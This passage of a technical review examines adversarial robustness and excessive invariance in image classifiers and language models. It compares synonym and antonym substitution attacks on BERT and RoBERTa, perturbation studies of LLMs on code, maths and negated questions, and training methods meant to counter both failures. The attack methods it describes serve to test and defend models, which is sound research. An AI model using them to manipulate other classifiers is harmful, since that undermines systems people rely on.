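Only the training differs between the start and end points, so SAFER must have caused the change. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks. But a second method, A2T, which is a more traditional form of adversarial training with synonyms, gave a different result. The table gives attack success rates from the final comparison, whose starting figures differ slightly from those above. QQP is the set of Quora questions.

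| Model and task | Synonym attack: ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Antonym attack: ordinary training | A2T | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

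Chen and colleagues write that both methods leave models more vulnerable to antonym attacks, but their figures hardly support this for A2T. With A2T, the success rate of antonym attacks rose by one or two percentage points against RoBERTa and fell against BERT, by almost nine points on QQP. A2T also protects less against synonym attacks than SAFER does, so the trade-off may appear only when a model becomes very robust to synonyms, or it may come from the way SAFER works.

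One possible cause is SAFER's synonym lists. Chen and colleagues took each word's "synonyms" from its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a system that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear near similar words, so they can end up close together in GloVe. If some synonym lists contained opposites, SAFER would have trained the model to give the old label after a real change of meaning, just as training with too large a pixel budget does with digits. Chen and colleagues do not report checking for this.

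The size of the trade-off also varies with the data and the type of edit. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 27% to 4%, while the success rate of antonym attacks rose only from 70% to 72%. When the researchers added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

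Antonym attacks succeeded about half the time against models with ordinary training. Like Gosch and colleagues' graph networks, these models missed many apparent changes of class even without robustness training.

### How often the assumed labels are wrong

All these percentages depend on the assumption that synonyms preserve the label and antonyms change it. Chen and colleagues point out exceptions to both rules. Replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. And if "great" becomes "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", the sentence still supports the conclusion that we should do something outdoors.

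The problem in the weather example is more serious than it looks because the antonym attack searches for a swap that leaves the model's answer unchanged, and replacing an irrelevant word is an easy way to do that. The model is then right to keep its answer, but the test counts the attack as successful. Some of BERT's seven-point rise could even be an improvement, if SAFER taught it to ignore irrelevant words. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms changed the meaning most of the time but report no human check of the labels. To check whether the labels should have changed, people would need to read the sentence pairs on which the two versions of BERT disagree.

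*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) provides human data on synonyms. In the study, 378 adults answered questions about texts that nine different attacks had altered. They gave the original label, positive or negative, to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones, a drop of about 17 percentage points. Their agreement with the original label was little better than chance for two of the attacks and did not fall significantly for four.

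When a text edit changes the correct answer, the reason is often a badly chosen word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that many of the replacements these attacks make are invalid. One attack replaced a word with "cosmos", which is a synonym for a different sense of that word.

Earlier human checks, which Chen and colleagues cite, had found that synonym attacks mostly preserve meaning and label. Part of the disagreement comes from what people were asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects that many studies asked only whether two texts were "similar", and two sentences that differ by one word can seem similar while meaning different things. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people who were asked directly whether a swap preserved the meaning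 tended to say it did not.

*TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, shows that an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label. For example, a negative film review can lose a detail and still be negative. The 17-point loss is therefore a better guide to wrong labels than the ratings of meaning.

### Code written from altered task descriptions

Large language models can write whole programs, which gives researchers another way to test whether a changed request leads to a changed answer. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. They altered each description up to ten times in a row, in one of three ways:

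- deleting a tenth of the remaining text at each step
- replacing a common word with an obscure technical term
- reversing a key word, such as "max" to "min"

The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, plus three that reason at length before answering: o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ismailov and Asanova ran each program on the tests for the original exercise. They took a pass to mean the model had kept the standard solution, and a failure to mean it had adapted. In some trials, they also replaced the function's descriptive name with the neutral word "solved".

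| Edit | Passed the original tests, name kept | Passed the original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure term inserted | 56% | 46% |
| Key word reversed | 46% | 34% |

By this measure, models adapted to a reversed word only 54% of the time, or 66% when the name was hidden. The reasoning models were tested only on descriptions with hidden names, and not on any with deleted text. They adapted to reversed words no more often than the other models, and kept the standard solution slightly more often after an obscure term.

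The models did barely worse after the deletions than on the full descriptions, where they already failed 8% to 15% of the exercises. This is less alarming than it sounds, because removing text does not specify a different task. If a function's name still reveals the task, the standard solution is a sensible guess, and the instructions required code, which discouraged asking for clarification. Ismailov and Asanova call the deletions harmless noise in one place and treat the high pass rate as over-robustness in another. They also say that 90% of the text was removed, but ten steps of the kind they describe would remove about 65%.

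The reversed words are the real test of invariance, but their scores are hard to interpret because nobody wrote new tests for the altered tasks. A program that fails the original tests may solve the new task or may be broken. One that passes may still be right if the edit did not affect the tests. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models under test, chose which words to reverse.

The obscure terms give a rough idea of how much this matters. In one exercise, "non-space characters" became "non-space phonemes", and every model still split the text at its spaces, though it is unclear what else they should have done. Yet such terms made programs fail the original tests 44% of the time, not far below the 54% for reversed words. Many failures after a reversed word may therefore be a general response to odd wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends controlling for this with a paraphrase that keeps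 the meaning and changes a similar share of the text.

Hiding the function's name also plausibly has two effects. It removes a conflict, since the description can specify a minimum while the name still refers to a maximum, and a model that follows the name has chosen one of two conflicting instructions. It also removes information, as the drop from 85% to 65% after deletions shows, so some of the apparent gain in adaptation is probably more wrong code.

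### Paraphrases, impossible questions and negation

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested both kinds of edit on the same 100 school mathematics problems. Six sets of edits, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences, did not change the correct answer. The seventh made the problems unanswerable, and the right response was to say so. Automatic checks removed about a fifth of the altered problems, leaving 4,473.

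Paraphrasing had little effect on the stronger models. On a score that gives more weight to larger changes, o4-mini got 96.5% on paraphrased problems, compared with 98.0% accuracy on the originals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91.7%, compared with 94.3%. GPT-4o-mini and the small model Phi-4-mini had lower accuracy on the originals and dropped by about as much.

All four models usually detected missing information, scoring 92% to 95%. In the code study, models filled the gaps instead, which suggests that asking for code affected that result. But when a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini detected it only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at mathematics, detected it 47% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, and Golsefid did not check its scores against human judgements.

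A model that correctly gives the same answer when a problem is reworded can still miss an edit that should change the answer. Edits that make a problem unanswerable are not invariance-based adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the problem then has no new correct answer and its true label is $\bot$.

Negating a question changes which answers are correct. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) turned questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a reasonable reply. For five of their eight models, the table gives the share of correctly answered original questions for which the model repeated its answer after negation. PopQA contains questions about real facts, while PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds supply documents about people with invented names.

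| Model | Average over all question sets | PopQA | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 57% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 59% | 34% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 32% | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 45% | 61% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 33% | 65% |

The correct labels are uncertain here too. An automatic judge rejected 17% of the negated questions, usually because "never" added a meaning about time. The rest are grammatical but odd, and the judge was told not to reject questions for being unnatural. A person who is asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might think the "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues did not test people, so their study doesn't show how often this would happen.

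The evidence suggests that stronger models handle paraphrases better, but it is mixed for edits that change the answer. Gemma 3 27B repeated its original answer much less often than the smaller Gemma model. Of the two newest models in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer slightly more often than Gemma 3 27B, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so much more often.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) measured how much negated wording changed 16 models' judgements of moral dilemmas. Reasoning lowered Grok 4.1's score on the paper's instability index from 0.47 to 0.20. Model size was a poor predictor of stability, and the most stable model was the mid-range Gemini 3 Flash. Training may matter more than size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which larger models were often less sensitive to negation, and only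 training to follow instructions reduced this pattern.

### Memorised answers as a rival explanation

Large language models do miss edits that should change the answer. None of these studies shows that robustness training is the cause, because none compares a large language model before and after such training. Chen and colleagues made that comparison only for BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller and work as classifiers.

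A model may instead recognise a familiar problem and recall its answer. The LeetCode exercises are public, and a model that writes the standard solution from a fragment of the description has probably seen the exercise. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles in 149 ways that changed the answer. The best of the eleven models they tested solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the original solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing one condition in a simple Chinese school problem often reduces accuracy by more than 60%.

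In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 competition problems, each with a small edit that changed the answer. The usual method still worked on the first version but failed on the second. The model o1-mini scored 95% on the first versions, compared with 94% on the originals, so it was not just repeating remembered answers. It scored 78% on the second versions.

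The second set is also harder, which accounts for part of the drop. After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One original problem asks for the chance that three presenters sit together at a round table of ten, which is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second presenter to sit between the other two, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12.

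Some weaker models had memorised more. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from a public training set, but only 7% after the easier edit. On problems from the matching test set, its score rose from 5% to 8%.

The negation results are also partly consistent with models answering from memory. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In Gemma 3 12B, they traced one component that uses words such as "Spain" to retrieve the answer. Negation cut that component's attention to those words from 36% to 9% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise finds that negation shifts models' internal preferences in a consistent direction, often without changing the answer. Redrawing a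 digit can similarly change a classifier's class scores without changing the predicted label.

But remembered facts cannot explain the repeats in PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, where the names are invented and the models had to find the answers in the documents. All five models in the table repeated themselves more often on SynthWorlds than on PopQA, and GPT-5.6 Luna also did so on PhantomWiki. The models may have learned a more general habit of answering the question that people usually ask.

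## Training methods that address both failures

Language models may repeat the usual answer because it was nearly always right in training. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) gave much the same explanation for excessive invariance in image classifiers and designed a training method to counter it.

### Removing the label from the unused values

Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network turns an image $x$ into class scores $z_s$ and unused values $z_n$. They reason in terms of mutual information, $I(y;z)$, which is how far knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. With ten equally common digits, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so no part of the network can contain more than 3.3 bits about the label. Because the network discards nothing, there are two ways to split the total:

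$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$$

The term $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is the information about the label that the unused values add to the scores. Ordinary training raises only $I(y;z_s)$. In the MNIST network this was close to 3.3 bits, but so was $I(y;z_n)$, since a second classifier could identify the digit from the unused values alone. The network therefore encoded the label in both the scores and the unused values, which is why its metamers could show a different digit.

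The remedy is to train the network and the second classifier against each other. The second classifier $D$ tries to read the label from the unused values, and the network learns to make that impossible. With $p$ for the probability that the scores give to the correct class, and $q$ for the probability that $D$ gives to it, the independence cross-entropy loss for one image is

$$\min_{\text{network}} \; \max_{D} \; \big(-\log p + \log q\big)$$

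If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.99, the loss is 0. If the network keeps $p$ at 0.99 but reduces $D$ to guessing among ten digits, so that $q = 0.1$, the loss falls to about −2.3. In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues add a third term that pushes the scores and the unused values further toward independence.

On MNIST, the new loss left ordinary test error about the same. The researchers also held the scores fixed and gradually swapped in another image's unused values. They judged the resulting pictures themselves and found that the digit no longer turned into the other image's digit and only the handwriting style changed.

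Their Theorem 6 states when the method should work. Write $I_{\text{Adv}}$ for information measured on altered images and $I_{\mathcal{D}}$ for information measured on the original data. The theorem concludes that $I_{\text{Adv}}(y;z_s) = I_{\mathcal{D}}(y;x)$, so the scores alone contain as much about the label after the attack as the whole image did before it. It makes three assumptions:

1. Training has succeeded completely, so $I_{\mathcal{D}}(y;z_n) = 0$.
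2. The attack does not make the unused values more informative about the label.
3. $I_{\text{Adv}}(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{\text{Adv}}(y;z_s)$. This excludes cases where the scores are informative only in combination with the unused values, as when the label depends on whether two bits differ and each part holds one of them.

The first two assumptions imply that the unused values contain no information about the label after the attack. Any information about the label in the altered image must therefore come from the scores, and the third assumption guarantees that the scores provide it on their own. The argument also assumes that the label is as reliably identifiable from the altered images as from the originals, but the theorem's statement does not list this assumption.

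Even then, the conclusion doesn't guarantee that the network classifies images correctly. If an attack swapped the scores for "3" and "5" on every image of those digits, the network would get all of them wrong, even though the scores would still contain all the information about the label.

### shiftMNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on shiftMNIST, a dataset they built by adding an easy clue to each training digit. In one version, the position of a single pixel near the left edge reveals the class, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture, and the test images pair digits with textures at random. The table gives the error on the changed test images. Error on images with the clue intact was below 1% throughout.

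| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The fair comparison is between the two invertible networks, and there the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The gaps to the ResNet are larger partly because its architecture is different. An error of 34.7% is still very high for MNIST, so the new loss did not stop the network from relying on the pixel.

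shiftMNIST is also an indirect test of invariance. Removing the pixel leaves the true label alone, so a network that changes its answer has, strictly, made a sensitivity-based error. It makes that error because it learned to ignore the shape of the digit, which is the excessive invariance that the researchers wanted to expose.

They did not report robustness to small perturbations, as Rauter and colleagues point out, so these experiments don't show whether a network that uses more of the image becomes easier or harder to fool with faint noise. The loss also requires an invertible network, because an ordinary one loses the information that a second classifier would need to read.

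### Rotating and shifting the training digits

Tramèr and colleagues tried randomising irrelevant features, a simpler remedy that their mathematical model suggests and that works with any architecture. They trained MNIST networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly, then adds noise within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which they varied from 0 to 0.4.

They measured both sensitivity and invariance failures. On the redrawn digits at 0.4, the networks trained this way agreed with people more often than networks trained on noise alone. But those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

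High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the budget grew, as Tramèr and colleagues had expected. Shifted and rotated 3s come closer to some 5s than the centred digits in MNIST do, so with a large budget the model increasingly has to give the label "3" to images that people read as a 5. This could be useful, because a sharp fall in robust accuracy would be a sign that the budget is too large, and plain MNIST gives no such sign.

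One reason for the partial success may be that rotations and shifts randomise only some of the irrelevant features. They hardly alter the number of bright pixels in an image, which Tramèr and colleagues give as an example of an overly robust feature.

### Training on redrawn digits

One simple method is to add invariance-based examples to the training set. Rauter and colleagues added 500 digits from Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack, using one small convolutional network and several orders of training. Sensitivity-based attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The last column shows how often the network agreed with people on the 100 hand-made digits, which were produced by a different process than the training images.

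| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based attacks | Invariance-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then redrawn digits with the algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then redrawn digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
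| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of attack together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the algorithm's own labels reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Rauter and colleagues describe each label as that of the "starting input", which is ambiguous because the attack combines two images. It could mean the digit being altered, in which case the label is wrong whenever the redrawing succeeds, or the digit it is supposed to become, in which case the label is wrong whenever the redrawing fails. With the automated $\ell_\infty$ attack, the redrawing failed more often than not. The second reading fits the results better, because a network that learns to call an image "5" when it still looks like a 3 will also misread ordinary 3s.

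Human labels fixed that problem, but training in two stages weakened robustness to sensitivity-based attacks. It fell from 88.9% to 52.1% when the model trained on the redrawn digits after adversarial training, presumably because nothing in the second stage maintained it. Mixing both kinds of example in every round worked better. Compared with adversarial training alone, this lowered robustness to sensitivity-based attacks by about 10 points and raised robustness to invariance-based attacks by 13.

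On the hand-made digits, the mixed training recovered over half of what the network had lost through adversarial training, but no version beat the standard, undefended network's 80.0%.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which attacks the classifier will face. If a share $\psi$ of attacks is invariance-based, overall robustness is $\psi$ times the last column plus $(1-\psi)$ times the column before it. The mixed training has the highest overall robustness when $\psi$ is between 0.43 and 0.898. At $\psi = 0.5$, its overall robustness is 75.0%, slightly higher than the 73.4% for adversarial training.

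The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the mixed network reached 87% and 76% on the two attacks, nearly matching adversarial training on one and standard training on the other. These are the study's most encouraging results, but the researchers picked them out afterwards from an unstable training curve. The study used one architecture, 500 extra training examples and 100 test images for each kind of attack, and the researchers call for larger experiments.

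### Pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart

Chen and colleagues also trained on both kinds of example, which programs can generate for text. For each training text $x$, their method, Balanced Adversarial Training, makes a version $x_f$ with synonyms and a version $x_o$ with an antonym. Training then moves the language model's internal representation of $x_f$ closer to that of $x$ and moves that of $x_o$ further away, alongside the usual training on correct labels.

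There are two versions of the extra loss, where $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \alpha\, d(x, x_f) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

The pairwise loss treats the two distances separately, while the triplet loss requires the antonym version to be further from the original than the synonym version is, by at least $m$. Chen and colleagues set $m$ to 1 and use a distance that they say ranges from 0 to 1, so neither maximum ever takes effect and both losses reduce to a weighted sum of $d(x, x_f)$ and $1 - d(x, x_o)$. For example, if the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the triplet loss is 0.9, and so is the pairwise loss with both weights at 1. Differences between their results therefore probably come from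 the weights.

The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Antonym attack: ordinary training | Pairwise | Triplet | Synonym attack: ordinary training | Pairwise | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5% | 35.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9% | 38.7% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 27.3% | 27.5% |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
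| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5% | 15.3% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% |

Both kinds of attack succeeded less often in every row, and accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most about one percentage point. BERT also improved against both attacks on two further datasets. The method improved robustness to synonym attacks much less than SAFER did, but SAFER made antonym attacks more successful. The method still has a trade-off, since giving the synonym term more weight made antonym attacks succeed more often.

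The antonym results may overstate the improvement. Training and testing use antonyms from the same dictionary, and a model could get a perfect score by changing its answer after every antonym swap. Chen and colleagues did not test for this overreaction, which would require antonym swaps that don't change the label. The extra loss also only separates the two texts, without specifying the new label.

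### Regions and budgets that vary between examples

Balanced Adversarial Training, the mixed training on digits, and Gosch and colleagues' label propagation on graphs have all been tested on both failures. Other methods change the size of the protected region or the label that training assigns within it. They address the fixed-budget problem more directly, but their results concern conventional robustness.

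Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, do away with the budget. They let the attacker move a training image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the set of points that are closer to that image than to any other training image:

$$\text{Vor}(x) = \{x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert z - x' \rVert \text{ for every other training image } z\}$$

In practice, the method checks only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes. It ignores images from the same class because there is no reason to confine the attack within that class. The attack follows the gradient and stops when the next step would leave the cell. Cells are small where classes lie close together and large elsewhere, so there is no need to choose $\varepsilon$.

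They argue for cells because, when data vary in only a few of many dimensions, fixed-size balls around the training points cover a tiny share of the space near the data. An attacker can use the rest. They prove that in one such case, training on balls needs exponentially more examples than a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose regions are the cells.

On MNIST, the resulting network was as robust as Mądry and colleagues' up to an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.3 and kept 76.3% accuracy at 0.4, where theirs had 2.6%. Part of that gap arises because Mądry and colleagues trained their network only for distances up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had the same average robustness over a range of perturbation budgets, but the new one was less accurate on unperturbed images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two fairly simple gradient attacks, so stronger ones might lower these scores.

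A cell solves the fixed-budget problem only if the true boundary lies about halfway between training examples of different classes. In the earlier two-dimensional task, where the sign of $x_1$ determines the label, training points at $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$ put the edge of the cell at the true boundary, $x_1 = 0$. If the second point is at $(-3, 0)$ instead, the edge moves to $x_1 = -1.25$, and training assigns the label + to $(-0.2, 0)$, whose true label is −.

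MNIST resembles the second case, because the gaps between its classes let every cell extend at least 0.368 in each direction, and probably close to 0.5 for most digits. The overlap calculation for the certified classifier applies here too. If the Voronoi network's 76.3% accuracy at 0.4 held against every attack, and people could redraw 88% of all digits within that distance, the network would misread a redrawn version of at least 64% of digits.

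A milder version of the same idea is to set a separate budget for each example, as Chowdhury and Urner propose. MMA, a method from 2020, also does this, adapting each image's budget to its distance from the classifier's current boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares MMA with ten other methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same architecture. MMA had the highest ordinary accuracy, 85.5%, and the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255, 37.2%.

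A fixed-budget test will penalise a method that deliberately protects some images less. The lower score is acceptable if those are the images whose true class can change within 8/255, but the benchmark does not separate them from the rest. MMA also measures distance to the classifier's boundary, which may be far from the true one. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets budgets by class rather than by image, and analyses how unequal budgets shift the boundary between two classes.

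### Labels other than the original one

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) find that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the data than robustness requires, along certain directions that attacks use. Their helper-based training counters this by adding examples that are deliberately given a different label from the original image. They report a notable gain in ordinary accuracy with no loss of robustness.

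*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds that more examples end up with an excessive margin as the budget grows, and it proposes moving the boundary less. An excessive margin is a plausible cause of invariance-based errors, because the model may keep the old label past the point where the true label changes. But both papers define a margin as excessive when it harms ordinary accuracy, and accuracy on a cleaned dataset can stay high even when the boundary is in the wrong place.

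In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) want a classifier to keep its answer when an altered image still shows the original class and to follow the true label when the class has changed. They require nothing if the image no longer shows any class. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255, at which only some attacks change the true class. Raising the bound in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%. They attribute this drop partly to training on images such as an attacked frog that partly resembles a deer but is still labeled "frog".

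Nobody can label millions of attacked images during training, so their oracle-aligned training relies on how it makes them. Up to 12/255 it is ordinary adversarial training. Beyond that it alternates between two kinds of example:

- For changes that should preserve the class, the attack raises the classification loss but pays a penalty for visible difference. Training then asks for the same output as on the clean image.
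- For changes that may alter the class, the attack has no such penalty. The target is a mixture of the network's output on the clean image and its output on an image attacked with a budget at least as large.

Suppose the network assigns the clean frog image 90% "frog" and 10% "deer", and the strongly attacked version 20% "frog" and 80% "deer". With a weight of 0.8 on the clean output and 0.2 on the attacked one, the target becomes 76% "frog" and 24% "deer". The network may then become less certain as the picture changes.

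Addepalli and colleagues removed each component in turn. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks use the network's gradients, while Square uses random search, which the researchers say mostly preserves the class.

| Version | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
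| No penalty for visible difference | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| No mixed target | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| Neither | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

The full method does best on unaltered images and at 8/255, and worst against the gradient attack at 16/255. Gradient attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures of another class, so the two points lost there may come from images whose correct label has changed. Checking this would require human labels for the attacked images, which the experiments lack.

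The researchers do offer one indirect check. They observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, and that their method's advantage over AWP, the leading earlier method, was greater on high-contrast images, as one would expect if the method mainly improved resistance to harmless changes. They also treat 8/255 as small enough to preserve every label, but Bartoldson and colleagues later found attacked images within that budget that people no longer recognised.

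### Learned distances

Oracle-aligned training penalizes visible differences using LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a network. LPIPS agrees with people's judgements of similarity much better than pixel distances do. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual version, based on a standard network, could not distinguish changes that preserve an image's class from changes that alter it, while a version based on an adversarially trained network could.

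Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so any learned distance will have errors. In this method, those errors are likely to match the classifier's, because Addepalli and colleagues compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training, and the mixed targets also come from that network. If the network is already invariant to the change that turns a frog into a deer, the distance between the two pictures is small and the mixed target is still "frog". Training then reinforces the invariance it should remove. An independent source of labels, such as Rauter and colleagues' ten participants, avoids this problem but takes much more work.

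### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Wang and Liu question the assumption that a robust network's remaining mistakes come from too much sensitivity. They compared an adversarially trained network's class scores before and after an attack and found that the scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training had made the network ignore the perturbation on those images and left the decision boundary too close to them. Another possible reason is that the scores on uncertain images are close together to begin with, so a small change can reverse the answer.

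Their Robust Perception training asks the scores to change in proportion to the perturbation. If $h(x)$ is the list of class scores and $\Delta$ the full attack, then

$$\lVert h(x + \alpha\Delta) - h(x) \rVert = \alpha\, \lVert h(x + \Delta) - h(x) \rVert$$

should hold for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In practice they check the midpoint. If the attack lowers the score for "frog" from 8 to 4, the score halfway should be 6. They add a penalty for departures from this to existing methods of adversarial training.

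The gains are small but fairly consistent. Adding the penalty to Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best combination raised the two accuracies by 3.2 and 1.2 points, respectively. Adding the penalty to one of the other methods lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points.

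All these tests used conventional attacks, and the new objective does not by itself rule out excessive invariance. A network whose scores never change satisfies the equation, because both sides are 0. The rest of the loss still rewards the original label throughout the perturbation budget, so Robust Perception training has the same conflict as before wherever the true label changes within that budget.

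Work on the conventional trade-off continues in 2026, for example in *Robust Alignment*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes only the last stage of a network, where a standard classifier multiplies the image's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang replaces this multiplication with a measure of how far the features lie from a typical point for each class. This distance reacts less to small changes in the features, which makes attacks harder but also blurs real differences between classes. Combining the two methods improved the robustness of existing adversarially trained models. Wang measures the harm from low sensitivity by accuracy on unaltered images, so a classifier that reads ordinary digits correctly but misses a redrawn one would show no loss.
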